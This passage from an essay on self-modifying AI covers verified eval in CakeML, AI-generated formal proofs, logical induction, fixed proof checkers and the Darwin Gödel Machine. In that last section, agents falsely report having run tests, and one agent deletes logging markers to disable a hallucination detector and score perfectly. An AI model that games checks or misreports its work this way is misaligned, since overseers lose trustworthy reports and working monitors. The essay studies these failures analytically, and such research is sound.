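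The other is a verified eval command. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues added one to CakeML in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023), after a long project that passed from one contributor to another. A running program can now compile new code and execute it, with a proof that the result behaves as the new code prescribes. CakeML's type checker normally rules out crashes before a program runs, but it can't do this for a program containing eval, because some of the code doesn't exist yet. The team's interactive program therefore runs the type checker on each new piece of code just before executing it, and they proved that this is safe. In a test, Candle used eval 4,356 times to load a basic library of mathematics. This took 98 seconds, compared with 75 for the unverified original.

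CakeML never frees the memory that new code occupies, so an agent that keeps rewriting itself by adding code would eventually run out of memory and stop. The command also runs only on Linux computers with one common type of processor, and the proof doesn't cover how the operating system grants permission to execute new code.

That leaves the library for model polymorphism, the rest of the proof about the suggester-verifier, and the slow reflection. The first two mostly require writing formal proofs, which AI systems now do well. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes work close to Kumar's own. Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, wrote a correctness proof of about 7,800 lines for one stage of a compiler in roughly 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a shorter proof about a related stage.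 The assistant used that earlier proof as a template, and people guided it in ordinary language but wrote none of the new proof.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the human guidance in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. Their system gave Claude Code one lemma at a time from the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run simultaneously, and returned the prover's error messages after each failed attempt. The system proved all 4,257 lemmas. The lemmas came from an existing library, so people had already decided what to prove, which is a good part of the work in a new project.

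AI systems have also produced formal proofs of new results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. They include a proof, checkable in the theorem prover Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of approximation. A month later Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. These results suggest that a small team with such models could probably finish the proofs in Kumar's four-person-year estimate within months, though nobody seems to have tried this on Botworld.

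Slow reflection might still be an obstacle. In *svenvs*, an undated project to build a self-improving system on top of Candle and CakeML, emberian still assumes the step that LCA is meant to justify, citing the processing power and memory needed to prove it.

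## Can a self-modifying system be trusted without such a proof?

In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 interview, Kumar mentions that logical inductors, another idea from MIRI, could solve the self-referential problem as an alternative to model polymorphism. A logical inductor learns to expect that its later conclusions will mostly be right, without ever proving that its later reasoning is sound.

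### Probability instead of proof

Standard probability theory has trouble with doubts about mathematics. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can have such doubts and reduce them by thinking for longer.

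The reasoner works like a stock market. Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for φ. A theorem prover slowly releases new theorems, while traders, which are fairly efficient programs, buy and sell at the current prices. If shares in φ and not-φ cost 30 cents each, a trader can buy both for 60 cents and be sure of $1 without knowing what φ means. A logical inductor is a market in which no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this by simulating the traders and setting each day's prices so that their combined orders gain almost nothing.

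A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n increases. The inductor therefore becomes confident in arithmetic for proofs of any practical length, which doesn't violate Gödel's theorem.

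The inductor also comes to trust itself. Very roughly, its self-trust property is:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose the inductor currently assigns a low probability to the claim that an update leaves the protected file intact. If it learned that it would later assign this claim a probability of more than 95%, it would raise its current probability to about 95% or more. This is a probabilistic version of a reflection principle.

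Deferring to tomorrow's probability can still fail when a sentence refers to that probability. Let φ be "tomorrow's probability for φ will be below 50%". If tomorrow's probability is 50% or more, φ is false, and today's inductor would be wrong to defer to it. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually just above p. The price of φ settles so close to 50 cents that no trader can tell whether it will end up above or below.

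Self-trust does not yet guarantee what a successor will do. The theorem concerns the same inductor on a later day, whereas a redesigned successor is a different program. It also concerns beliefs, and the algorithm doesn't choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought. Worse, the property holds only in the long run, with no computable bound on how long that is, so a parent that must approve an update today can't tell whether its self-trust is justified yet. Even if each of a successor's actions is independently 99.9% likely to be safe, the chance that 5,000 of them are all safe is below 1%. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call their algorithm impractical, and Kumar's "could" is about as much as the results support.

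### An agent with no reason to change itself

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport turn from beliefs to actions in *Understanding Trust*. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof repeatedly combines two statements to get a third, which is certain if the first two are. But an agent that is 90% sure of ψ and 90% sure that ψ implies φ may be only 80% sure of φ. Armstrong's observation removes the obstacle but doesn't show that any agent tiles. Demski and his colleagues try to show that some do.

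In this setting, an agent has a table that lists an action for every observation it might make, and a self-modifying action overwrites entries in the table. For example, a delivery robot might solder its circuits in the morning so that it has to turn left at a junction in the afternoon. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged, such as waving the soldering iron without touching anything.

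The robot follows updateless decision theory (UDT), so it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what it would observe. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any table that includes soldering, another table without it produces the same behaviour. The result is easy to prove but not very useful, since an agent that has filled in its whole table already knows everything it will ever do.

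UDT 1.0 works out each action only when it is needed. Demski and his colleagues prove that it doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, given five assumptions:

- Each modification overwrites a single entry other than its own and can't insert a further modification.
- Soldering in a left turn is worth exactly as much as waving the iron about when the robot is going to turn left anyway.
- The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the afternoon, although it needn't know which way it will turn.
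- It is certain that the turn that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination of morning and afternoon actions.
- It expects at least as much from "whichever turn the calculation picks" as from the best particular turn it could name now.

In the proof, soldering in a left turn is worth no more than taking the best ordinary morning action and then the best turn the robot could name. That plan is worth no more than taking the same morning action and then whichever turn the calculation picks. The robot will make that turn anyway, so it gains nothing by soldering.

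The last assumption is very demanding. Demski compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concedes that this nearly violates the Vingean principle. The setting also leaves out the kind of change Kumar cares about most. A modification can fix one response in advance, but it can't give the robot a better planner. The theorem might help show that an agent won't remove its own safeguards, but it gives the agent no way to evaluate a more capable successor.

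Demski and his colleagues hope that logical induction will eventually replace their unrealistic probabilities. One difficulty is that UDT relies on an agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything.

### A checker that never changes

Fallenstein and Kumar point out a much simpler solution for their operating system. It could accept an update only if there is a proof that the new version leaves the file alone until someone replaces it, and the code that handles updates, including the proof checker, stays exactly the same. The designers must still establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that what its logic proves is true, but they only have to do this once because every later version has the same checker.

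Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle because the system never has to prove a reflection principle. It checks one proof and compares two pieces of code. The designers prove the principle themselves, which requires only one strongly inaccessible cardinal, whereas model polymorphism requires an assumption about any number of them.

The drawback is that the checker can never improve. This may matter little for a suggester-verifier agent, whose intelligence is almost all in the suggester. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a theorem prover, Milawa, that does allow some improvement. Users can replace its whole checker if they prove that the new one accepts only what the old one could already prove, so the checker can become faster but can't prove anything more.

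Amin has built a small system in which modifications must come with proofs. It is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs on the one above it, and a program can rewrite the rules of the interpreter running it. A gate between the levels accepts a rewrite only with a proof, checked in Lean, that the new rules are a conservative extension of the old ones, meaning that every program that already worked still gives the same result.

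In the notation Amin uses, the function comes first, so (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. The expression (2 3 4) would normally be an error, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes a number in first place multiply whatever follows it. The gate admits this change, and (2 3 4) then evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. Since (+ 1 2) would then evaluate to 6, no proof can show that the change is a conservative extension, and the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

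As in the suggester-verifier, people have to trust only the small program that checks the proofs, here called the kernel. Changes may come from a person, a search program or a language model. The gate's own policy can also change, but only through the gate one level up.

Conservative extension is a convenient policy because an extension of an extension is still an extension of the original, so nobody needs to foresee later proposals. But it would block most bug fixes, since fixing a wrong answer changes a result. It also doesn't restrict changes to cases that used to be errors. If an error was all that kept a program from overwriting the file, a conservative extension could remove that error. Amin's design allows other policies, such as requiring that each change satisfy a full specification, but then someone has to write the specification.

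Keeping the checker fixed is one example of holding a "meta level" constant while everything below it becomes more capable. Some alignment researchers would be content with a fixed learning algorithm, because it may be easier to analyse than a system that can redesign everything, and the AI it produces could still become very powerful. Others reply that people who train a model know the learning algorithm but not the algorithms the model ends up using, so they can't rule out that it contains a planner with its own approach to self-improvement. Proving what training would eventually converge to doesn't help much, because real training stops long before then.

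A good enough guarantee for the whole system would also cover any planner inside it, but finding such a guarantee is the original problem. A fixed proof checker is better placed to provide one than a fixed learning algorithm, because it examines each update directly, regardless of how the update was produced. However, it can only check changes that pass through it, so the proof about each new version must also rule out ways to bypass the checker.

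### Testing successors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine was designed to rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no implementation was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. Even then, researchers dropped the requirement that the system prove a rewrite beneficial.

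Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with programming tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system selects a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent looks at records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and programs it into a copy of itself. The system then tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

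After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Self-modification itself seems to have helped, since progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes. The improvements also carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

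Tolerating bad results also helped. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice dropped below its parent's score before beating every earlier agent. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line. Tolerating temporary drops in performance is a reasonable way to search for better coding agents, but few people would want to tolerate temporary drops in safety for the sake of later generations.

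The system rewrote less of itself than its name suggests, because the language model and the code that ran the archive and selected parents never changed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a later system, Hyperagents (2026), that can also edit how it makes modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Kumar also wanted to judge a parent by all its descendants, but by their safety, which a productivity score doesn't measure.

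Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in their main experiments, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits. They had more trouble in a smaller experiment on hallucinated tool use, where the language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code log special markers around genuine tool use, and checked whether the model imitated the markers in its own text. They told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them. One agent still got a perfect score of 2, after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the markers from the log, which disabled the detector without solving the problem. Another agent scored 1.67 by reducing the hallucinations.

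The cheating agent would have ranked first on a benchmark. The researchers caught it because they read the code, which gets harder as successors multiply and become more complicated. Tests also miss rare failures. An agent that does something disastrous on one task in a thousand has about an 82% chance of getting through 200 tasks without incident, and Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 for any agent during the SWE-bench search. Running more tasks helps with rare failures, but not with situations unlike any of the tests, or with a successor that can tell when it is being tested. A good score for one successor is also weak evidence about the successors it will build.

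Proofs also have a serious disadvantage, because they concern a model of the world. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. A new testing tool might help one agent and confuse another, and only a trial will show which. But Kumar's verifier doesn't require proof that a change is an improvement. Designers could therefore use tests to find useful changes and proofs to exclude a few specific disasters. A fixed rule against editing the markers would have stopped the cheating agent, without any proof that its other changes were good.

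### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Benja Fallenstein argued about this in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a LessWrong post. Steinhardt's main point was that a parent doesn't have to evaluate every possible successor, because it can choose one that is easy to reason about. The parent might divide the states of the world into a finite number of regions and list every move between regions that the successor could cause. The list may include moves that never happen, but if none of them leads to a bad region, the successor is safe. A computer can check this, and engineers have verified quite complex systems with such methods. Steinhardt also noted that people predict themselves and each other fairly reliably without running into Löb's theorem. He wanted to see a concrete case in which the theorem would cause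 trouble, because everything he knew from working on AI and verification suggested that it wouldn't.

Fallenstein agreed that many individual programs are easy to verify, but thought this missed the point. Steinhardt had suggested that an AI accept only changes with a proof of safety, but trusting such an AI already requires a reflection principle. People can assume one about the first AI, but each AI must then assume one about the next. The millionth AI's design may rest on principles that neither the first AI nor its makers understand, so nobody can list its regions and moves in advance. People can only argue that it is safe because of how it came about, and Löb's theorem blocks this argument.

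Fallenstein also accepted that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Suppose an AI makes a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one change corrupts them is about 63%. Careful informal judgement is rarely nearly that reliable, and Fallenstein knew of no way to achieve that reliability except formal proof.

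This is a good argument for proofs, but it doesn't show that a system has to prove its own reflection principle. A fixed checker can examine a billion changes without such a proof, as long as its logic is sound and no change can bypass it. The changes also don't all carry a separate risk. If an AI replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one, it only has to prove that both put every list in the same order, which doesn't require it to reason about whether its own logic can be trusted.

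Steinhardt seems to be right about the systems people are building now. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself without proofs, and it went wrong when an agent found a way around a measurement. Fallenstein's case is much stronger for a system that has to replace its own standard of proof over many generations, after people can no longer follow the changes. The weakness in his case is that he could describe such a system only in outline. He told Steinhardt that he couldn't write down a self-rewriting general AI that runs into the obstacle, because he couldn't write down any general AI.
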